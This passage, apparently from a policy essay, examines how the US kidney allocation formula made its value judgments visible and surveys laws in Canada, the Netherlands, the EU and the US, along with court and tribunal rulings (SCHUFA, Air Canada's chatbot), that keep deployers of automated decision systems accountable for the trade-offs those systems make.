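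Walter would be ahead for both kidneys if his antibodies ruled out 98% of donors. The 2012 proposal gives such patients 24.4 extra points and places them above nearly everyone else nearby. In 2010, patients who could accept almost any donor received about 17 compatible offers a year, while those with the most antibodies received 0.09, or about one every eleven years.

The 20% limit was a value judgment, and OPTN treats patients on either side of it very differently. When OPTN uses the EPTS score to predict which of two recipients will live longer, the prediction is right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score can distinguish Nadia from Walter fairly well, but not a patient at 20% from one at 21%. Using every available medical factor would raise accuracy only to about 72%, so the committee lost little accuracy by choosing a formula that patients can calculate themselves.

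Age still accounts for almost three quarters of Walter's raw score. The legal objection to age matching therefore changed how the formula uses age more than it reduced age's importance in allocating the best kidneys.

### What the audits found, and what the formula left out

According to Robinson, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. A likely reason is that waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a patient joined the list. Patients with poor access to health care often joined late, and the old rule penalised them for it.

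Other results are less favorable. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for most of a rise in deaths after the reform. An Australian economic evaluation, *Deceased donor kidney allocation*, found that giving the best kidneys to the patients with the best prospects, roughly the American rule, produced the lowest net benefit of the options it compared. Giving the worst fifth of kidneys to the fifth of patients with the shortest life expectancy produced the highest. *Fixing a Mismatch* similarly criticizes the American system for having no rule to steer older kidneys quickly to older patients who might not live to receive a better one.

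The registry's analysts found that the local zone where a patient was listed had more undue influence on the patient's chances than any other factor, and median waits differed more than twofold between groups of states. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found that the debate had hardly discussed these zones. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away. Within days, OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. It later removed the zones for kidneys too, and now gives priority to patients listed within 250 nautical miles of the donor.

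A mistake in one of the formula's inputs also lasted for years. Patients not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time once a test shows kidney function of 20 or below. From 1999, a common equation adjusted Black patients' results in a way that could overestimate their kidney function by up to 16%, WHYY reports. A patient whose true result was 18 could get a result of almost 21 and so collect no waiting time. The threshold of 20 was public in OPTN's rules, but the error was in how laboratories calculated kidney function.

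In 2023 OPTN required hospitals to find the affected patients and restore their lost time, so staff searched through old records. The correction gave Black candidates a median of 1.7 years, according to American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026). That adds 1.7 points in the formula, nearly as much as Nadia's whole wait. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that the policy was associated with more transplants for Black patients. A nephrologist quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* says other groups did not lose transplants as a result, but getting onto the list remains difficult.

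OPTN has also removed the donor's race from the kidney score. The original equation assigned a Black donor's kidney about a 20% higher risk of failure than an otherwise similar one. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) compares the scores and the share of unused kidneys before and after the change, so the committee that requested the report can check the change's effects.

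### Kidneys that bypass the list

A public formula does little for patients if the people who place the organs don't follow it. The organisations that recover kidneys sometimes skip patients on the list, usually to save a kidney that many hospitals have refused or seem likely to refuse. *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (Hooper Lundy, 2025) reports that out-of-sequence transplants rose from 342 in 2020 (2% of deceased-donor kidney transplants) to 2,927 in 2023 (16%). *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports 4,595 in 2024, and ConsultantLive's article of the same title puts their share at 22.6%.

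The best argument for skipping patients is that a kidney deteriorates while coordinators call one hospital after another, and may end up being discarded. But Yu also found that the median position at which coordinators left the list fell from 393 to 28, which makes it much harder to call those kidneys unwanted. The proportion of kidneys discarded also rose between 2020 and 2023, although it might have risen further if coordinators hadn't skipped patients, especially if more of the kidneys came from older or sicker donors.

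Unlike Australia's home-care assessors, kidney coordinators can depart from the formula's result with little explanation. Each time they do, they make a value judgment that the patients they skip will probably never hear about. Researchers can at least count these departures by comparing who got a kidney with who was next on the list, but only if coordinators keep honest records. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* found that some coordinators use codes that hide the practice.

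In February 2025, the government ordered OPTN to deal with the problem. OPTN (2025) replied with plans for clearer definitions and better enforcement. The plans could make coordinators more accountable, but they need to allow skipping ahead when it actually saves a kidney.

### One score instead of categories

OPTN also wants to replace the formula's strict categories with a single score for each patient. The new system, called continuous distribution, would give every factor a weight and add up the results (OPTN, 2025). A patient would no longer lose all priority for the best kidneys by moving from 20% to 21%. OPTN's January 2025 paper, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, says that the transplant community would be able to see how much weight each factor has.

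That paper was a progress report and did not propose a policy change. In May 2026, OPTN's rulebook still listed a November 2025 revision of tissue-typing tables as its latest update, so patients were still waiting under the older system of categories. A single score would make the weights easier to compare, but agreeing on them would be no easier. Somebody would have to decide, for example, how many years of waiting should count as much as a good chance of living another twenty years.

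### What kept the choice visible

Publishing the alternatives was probably more important than publishing the weights. A list of weights shows patients how a formula works, but they may still assume it is the only reasonable one. UNOS's table showed five possible rules and the trade-offs of each, so anyone disadvantaged by the final choice could see that the board had rejected a rule that would have helped them. Rubel, Castro and Pham think people are owed this kind of account, which Stanford never gave for its vaccine formula.

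Patients also had someone to question. OPTN's bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for patients, donors and their families, and the committee's chair explained its choices to reporters. A separate registry analyses the results, so people who don't run the system also check it. UnitedHealth, by contrast, oversaw its forecasting software through an internal board whose documents became an issue in court.

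None of this proves that OPTN was less interested in avoiding blame. Hundreds of people took part in the reform, which can leave nobody in particular to blame. The Department of Justice's objection also gave the committee a convenient reason for dropping age matching. The case is good evidence that a value judgment can stay visible, but not that visibility changes whom patients blame when they miss out on a kidney, which nobody seems to have measured.

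The process was also slow and unequal. If OPTN's estimate is right, patients lost 8,380 years of life for each year of delay, or about 2,100 by the stricter count. Robinson says participants gradually wore each other down until they could accept an imperfect compromise. He also found the documents too complicated to understand without help from insiders, which gives power to the experts who explain them. Patients who can attend a meeting on a weekday evening probably already have good access to care.

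Patients who never get on the waiting list have even less influence. Hospitals decide whom to list, and regulators can penalise a hospital when too many of its transplants fail. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." A hospital may therefore turn away someone who lives alone or has trouble getting to appointments, and changing the weights can't help patients who aren't on the list.

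### Copying the process elsewhere

Kidney allocation is unusually well suited to public debate. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, and many of the people involved had known one another for years. OPTN also depends on the public's willingness to donate organs, so it has a strong reason to show that it allocates them fairly. A company that screens job applicants or predicts nursing-home stays has no comparable need for the public's trust, and most of the people it affects will never meet.

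The simulations would be the easiest part to copy. The city housing office with too many reports of damp could run last year's reports through three rules and publish how many families with children, older tenants and disabled tenants each rule would have helped sooner. This would take far less than ten years and need no permanent national body. Without such a body, though, nobody may be responsible for repeating the exercise when circumstances change, and a city that does its own analysis can leave out an awkward comparison.

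An opaque model makes individual results harder to explain, but it does not prevent this kind of test. The chart that helped defeat LYFT showed the ages of the people who would get kidneys, and people could object to it without understanding the equations. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* makes the same point about a British system that ranks patients by how much a new liver is expected to extend their lives. One liver specialist said nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

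Ranking by benefit had favoured the young in the American kidney simulations, so the British result would have been hard to guess from the stated aim. Patient groups had warned of the bias, and a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed it. A published simulation could have revealed it before the system ranked anyone, if someone had thought to break down the results by age. People can easily miss a comparison even when the data exist. In the American kidney debate, the analysts had figures on geography, but hardly anyone discussed them until a patient sued.

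Robinson argues that however complicated a system becomes, "there's always a whiteboard somewhere", meaning a place where people decide what they want it to do. This is true of a model's goal and the tests it has to pass, but less true of what it learns from its data. To find out what it has learned, its designers would have to run a simulation and repeat it whenever they changed the model.

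## Laws and designs that keep responsibility with the deployer

Most deployers depend less on public trust than the American kidney network does, and will explain their value judgments only if a law, a court or a contract requires them to. Existing rules and proposals each block some ways of escaping blame but usually leave others open.

### A named owner and a signed statement

An organisation can lose track of who is responsible for a decision without anyone planning it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call a structure an "ethics sink" if responsibility is lost because people treat a machine as able to bear it. They argue that people create ethics sinks through choices about the technology and the institution around it. Because using AI does not make these sinks inevitable, they consider an institution that allows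 one negligent.

Their remedy starts by clearly linking every decision that AI affects to a person who answers for it. That person needs the freedom to choose and something to lose. Someone with something to lose but no freedom to choose is a moral crumple zone, as UnitedHealth's care coordinators are if the plaintiffs are right about the coordinators' targets.

Schmitz and Bryson also want people to be able to verify a system's results. This works well for facts. If an AI marks where two documents disagree, a clerk can check the marks without understanding the model. But no clerk can verify that a child with asthma should come before an elderly tenant with a weak heart. The clerk can only check whether the system followed a decision about who comes first, so someone has to make that decision and write it down.

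For the city housing office with too many reports of damp, a signed statement might contain these fictional entries:

- **Goal:** 20 of the 40 weekly inspections go to homes with young children and 20 to tenants over 70, with the worst damp first in each group.
- **Who loses:** on last year's reports, 90 disabled tenants under 70 would have waited about three weeks longer than before.
- **Rejected alternative:** ranking everyone by medical risk, which would have required health records.
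- **Owner:** the chair of the housing committee, whose approval lapses after six months.

The office also needs a rule for cases the statement doesn't cover. If the system's choices in those cases count as the owner's, the office gains nothing by keeping the statement vague, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Without limits, this rule would be harsh on an owner who could not have foreseen a gap. A fairer version would make the organisation compensate people for any harm, but blame the owner personally only for gaps that ordinary testing would have revealed or that were left unfixed after a complaint.

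The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for assessing, testing and explaining its automated systems. But it also let the head of the department name "any other person" instead, even someone junior. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require a "senior official", who must also approve the assessment.

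Naming an official who only runs the system may still protect the politician who chose its goal. Bertelli and Van Ryzin found that politicians lost fewer votes over a failure when people could identify a responsible administrator. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh equity against efficiency. An official can answer for administrative errors, but whoever had the power to choose the trade-off should answer for political ones.

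England's exam grades are the closest thing to a test of this requirement. Gavin Williamson's signed letter let anyone check who had set the goal, although the prime minister still blamed an algorithm. But the letter was unusually specific, and a principal can evade the requirement by signing a vague promise to "balance fairness and efficiency". One way to detect this is to ask two people who have never seen the system to rank the same 20 cases using the statement. If their rankings have little in common, the statement leaves much undecided.

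### Publication and assessment before use

A signed statement does little good if nobody outside the organisation can read it. Canada's directive requires departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so a department cannot avoid it by calling the output advice. The assessment places each system at one of four levels:

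| Impact of the decisions | Must a person make the final decision? | Who approves the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Level I, little or none | No | No special approval |
| Level II, moderate | No | No special approval |
| Level III, high | Yes | Head of the department |
| Level IV, very high | Yes | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it. A department can lower its score somewhat by declaring enough safeguards in the assessment. But once the assessment has set a level, only a new assessment can change it, and putting the required safeguards in place does not, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The approvals make it hard for senior people to say later that they had never heard of a system.

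Compliance is the weak point. Departments had published only 18 assessments in about five years, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. People outside government can't calculate a compliance rate from that figure because they don't know how many systems needed an assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa remarks that the assessments are meant to be public "(and some are)".

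A public list of systems would help with that. In November 2025, the Government of Canada announced a register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and pointed out that the government has over 200 departments and agencies. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still fall under the directive, which covers, for example, a tool that helps an officer assess someone's claim.

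The entries mostly describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save. Das and colleagues found that the entries rarely explain how staff learn to use the tool, when staff may disagree with it or how it might fail. The entry for a system that checks identity documents, for example, uses the phrase "when certain criteria are met". A person whose documents are rejected can learn from the entry that the system exists, but not what to argue against. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it there.

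The Dutch register, which has a longer history, held 109 algorithms in December 2022 and 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). Four large cities accounted for 118 of the 291, and most municipalities had published none. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025) that the total had reached 1,000 by September 2025.

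The national total gives little indication of how complete the register is, but a finance ministry letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, allows a comparison for the tax authority. The authority had counted 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people, dealt with 39 of them and published 35 entries. The defence ministry had registered two applications by June 2025, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025). Parliament had asked every ministry for a plan to register algorithms with a significant impact, and the government to consider making registration a legal duty. This pressure probably helped to fill the register, but a fuller register does not show that anyone has used it to hold a deployer to account.

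Organisations can avoid these duties without breaking any rules. Canada's directive excludes test environments, which gives a department a reason to call a working system a pilot. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so older systems may be exempt. The directive applies only to federal institutions. A general AI bill for companies lapsed before the 2025 election, although Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that a privacy bill from June 2026 contains some duties on automated decisions.

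### Europe's postponed duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers, including companies, of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the people who oversee such a system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority matters because a reviewer without it can only sign off on the system's output.

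Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants does not have to do it. The text at European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things to describe:

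1. how the deployer will use the system;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups it is likely to affect;
4. what harm it might do to them;
5. how people will oversee it;
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs.

None of the six items requires the deployer to state which aim it put ahead of another, or which alternative it rejected. The housing office could list elderly tenants as a group at risk without admitting that it had chosen to put them second. In similar cases, a deployer can also rely on an assessment by the system's provider, so the provider may write the account instead. The legal scholar Gill-Pedro argues that EU law leaves public authorities free to demand broader assessments than Article 27 does, or to decide against using AI. If so, a city could add a statement of trade-offs to its own assessments without a change in EU law.

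These duties do not apply yet, so there are no compliance figures. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that businesses needed more time because many of the technical standards and guidelines were unfinished.

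The text that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted also exempts systems already in use on the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private insurer could therefore buy software in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it changes the design significantly, which gives it a reason not to improve the software.

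### Software settings as public rules

Before a US agency adopts a binding rule, it must usually publish a draft and consider the public's comments, a process called notice and comment. An agency can sometimes get the same effect as a new rule by changing a setting in its software. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that some of these changes should also go through notice and comment.

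His clearest example is the tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain someone. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Kentucky also changed what a risk tool recommended to its judges, but it did so through a law that legislators had to vote on.

Talbert's other example is the software that examiners must use for first decisions on disability claims. It takes them through screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. If the software makes a legally valid argument hard to enter, the explanation will not contain it, and a judge who later reviews the case has no reason to ask why it is missing. The Social Security Administration once changed the software to stop examiners from inadvertently applying a particular rule to decide claims. This change is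 weaker evidence of hidden policymaking, because it may only have enforced the existing regulation.

Talbert would require notice and comment only for systems that meet three conditions: officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design limits the lines of reasoning that the law allows; and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Agencies would have to disclose the main design features, but not the source code. This would prevent them from presenting a policy choice as a technical update.

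The second condition may be too narrow. Kentucky could have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14, and far fewer defendants would have received the recommendation. Judges could have reasoned as before, so the change might not count as a limit on reasoning. It would be safer to require public comment on any setting that noticeably changes who gets what.

An agency could evade the requirement by making a tool officially optional while penalising staff who ignore it. It could also ask for comments on a goal so vague that nobody can object. Public comments seem to have mattered in the kidney reform because people could see simulations of who would gain and lose, so the draft rule should come with similar figures.

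Frequently updated models are harder to fit into this process because an agency cannot invite comments on a new version every week. Santoro suggests deciding beforehand what a system may optimise, when it must stop for review, and which results should pause it automatically. The public could comment on those limits, and the agency could require a vendor to show that its system stays within them before it awards the contract.

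### When advice counts as a decision

Companies that supply scores often describe them as advice and say that whoever receives the score makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

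Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects on people if they rest solely on automated processing. When a woman who had been refused a loan challenged her credit score, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain the score, so this argument left her with nobody to question. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case reported that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores almost every time.

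The test depends on how the lender uses the score, whatever anyone calls it. If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants who score below a certain point, its claim to decide for itself is weak, even if an employee signs every refusal. If it refuses 600, the claim is much stronger. The court set no percentage, so companies can dispute cases in between, and a lender might approve a few low scorers just to look independent. The GDPR also allows automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or a law authorises them, usually with a right to human review.

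The UK, however, has relaxed its limits on automated decisions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *UK Introduces New Legislation Amending Privacy Laws* (2025). The EU was also still negotiating changes to the GDPR in July 2026, according to White & Case, so the law applied in the SCHUFA ruling may change too.

### Answering for a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

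British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

The outcome resembles vicarious liability, the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can best afford the losses. But the rule is hard to apply directly to AI because it requires a delegate who has committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one because it is not a legal person. The rule also does not normally cover independent contractors, so a deployer might argue that a vendor's system is like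 a contractor.

The tribunal avoided both problems by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own. If other courts do the same, deployers will not be able to argue that the AI acted alone. Courts would also instruct jurors clearly to assign the AI's share of the fault to the company, which should keep jurors from shifting it to the victim.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement that cost someone money. Much of the anger about algorithms concerns decisions that are lawful and accurately calculated. A tenant who waits longer for an inspection because the city put families with children first has probably suffered no legal wrong, so the tenant cannot use liability law to make the city explain its choice. A company can also treat compensation as a cost of doing business and leave the system unchanged.

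### Reasons, appeals and an auditor

A right to an explanation can help people who have no grounds to sue. Canada's directive requires departments to explain decisions in plain language, to give an individual explanation with every refusal for higher-impact decisions, and to tell people how to challenge a decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer even when a person made the final decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. That right was due to start in August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it directly. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the articles that define them, so deployers can argue that they owe nobody an explanation before December 2027.

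But appeals are better at correcting wrong inputs than questionable rules, as in Australia's home-care reviews. Even if a reviewer made an exception for Frank, the fictional Australian who lost 30 points because his wife looks after him, people in his position who had not appealed would still lose the points. Someone therefore needs the power to question the goal.

An independent auditor could do this, and algorithms are in one way easier to audit than people. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, point out that a deployer can open an algorithm completely to a trusted auditor, even if it has good reason to hide the details from people who might game the system. This works for simple formulas like Australia's. With a large trained model, the auditor would have to rely mostly on testing how it treats different cases. Canada's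 directive reserves the government's right to inspect and test a vendor's software and to let outsiders audit it, so a department cannot claim that the vendor's secrets prevent it from answering.

Auditors also need powers of their own, or a department can merely "note" their recommendations, as Australia's did with its Ombudsman's. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, will be harder to ignore. Under the text that the Council of the EU adopted, it can inspect premises, order explanations of AI systems and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. But its job is to enforce the AI Act, and the Act does not specify how to weigh a day of nursing care against its cost.

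If an auditor could write a new goal, the deployer could blame the auditor for it. It would be better to let the auditor suspend a goal, restore the previous rule and give the owner 60 days to publish a new signed decision. The owner might keep Frank's 30-point deduction, but would have to choose it again after seeing its effects. Deployers could still hire a friendly auditor, limit the audit to the arithmetic and use the clean report as an excuse. It would help if a public body chose the auditor and every report listed the value judgments the auditor had not examined.

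### Whether accountability makes officials defensive

Christopher Hood's work gives reason to doubt that all this would improve decisions. In *The Blame Game* and a 2007 article on transparency and blame avoidance, he argued that officials adapt to scrutiny in ways that can make it useless or harmful. They may write less down, follow a protocol where it makes no sense, or spend their time on paperwork to protect themselves. A housing manager who has to sign a statement of trade-offs might settle the real trade-offs by phone, choose the ranking that is easiest to defend, or refuse to use a system that would have helped tenants.

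Schmitz and Bryson describe a related idea from Hood and his colleague Martin Lodge, the "public service bargain". Officials accept narrow limits on what they may do, and in return they carry little personal blame as long as they stay within them. If a law names an official but leaves the limits in place, the official loses that protection from blame and is still bound by the limits.

The objection fits some of the evidence from earlier cases, in which fear of blame made people more cautious or more obedient but not more accurate. Bail judges became harsher after a local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, although the other defendants had not become more dangerous. In the forecasting experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, managers who faced awkward questions from their board corrected a human expert's bad advice less when following it protected them.

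In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose opinions they do not know. People who learn that they must justify a choice only after committing to it are more likely to defend it. These findings favour having the system's owner sign a statement before the system starts over holding an inquiry after it has failed. They also favour judging owners more by how they decided than by how things turned out.

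A law could exempt owners from personal penalties for bad results if they had published the trade-offs, tested the system and answered complaints. The organisation would still have to compensate the people harmed. Owners who left the goal vague would get no such protection, so staying silent would be riskier than disclosing the trade-offs, which is the reverse of what Hood describes.

This answers only part of the objection. No rule can stop officials from settling matters by phone before they write the official reasons, and laboratory participants have less to lose than a minister. Some officials may also avoid AI altogether, as Hemesath and colleagues predict, unless the law also requires them to justify the old way of deciding. The old way also involves value judgments, such as prioritizing home inspections for tenants who phone most often. A government could try the new bargain in half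 of its housing offices, then compare the two halves on how specific their statements are and how often they change a rule after complaints.

### Slower decisions and unequal exceptions

Assessments, comments and audits delay help for people who need it. Suppose the housing office's new system would find five more urgent cases a week than the old one. During eight weeks of public comment, the office would then miss 40 urgent cases that the new system would have found. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the comments reveal a flaw, which would otherwise push three urgent cases a week too far down the list. If the office expects to use the system for two years, the flaw would affect 312 cases, and the comments would save 62 of them on average, more than the 40 missed during the delay. If it expects to use the system for only six months, the comments would save about 16, and the office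 should start at once.

The amount of process should depend on how long a system will run and how much harm it can do, as it partly does under Canada's four levels. An emergency is a reason to shorten the process, but rarely to drop it. Stanford had only days to distribute its vaccines, but it could have published a count of the chosen staff by type of job a day or two before the first injections. This would have taken almost no effort, and anyone who saw the count could have noticed within minutes how few residents and fellows were on the list.

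The other drawback is inconsistency, since appeals and overrides can treat people with the same needs differently. The Australian government makes a good point that a fixed rule at least treats everyone alike. Appeals and overrides may also make decisions worse. Dowding and Taylor cite a study in which an algorithm detected lies better than people did, but accuracy fell when people could overrule it.

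But appeals reduce consistency mainly when they change one result at a time. Suppose 200 people each get 10 hours of home care a week, and 20 of them need four more hours for a reason the questionnaire misses. If four of the 20 appeal and win, they get the extra hours and the other 16 don't. If a successful appeal instead leads the owner to correct the formula, all 20 get the extra hours, which takes 80 hours a week instead of 16. If the budget is fixed, the owner would have to sign for a cut of about 27 minutes a week to the care of each of the other 180 people.

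The American kidney network made this kind of correction when it had hospitals restore Black patients' lost waiting time without requiring each patient to appeal.
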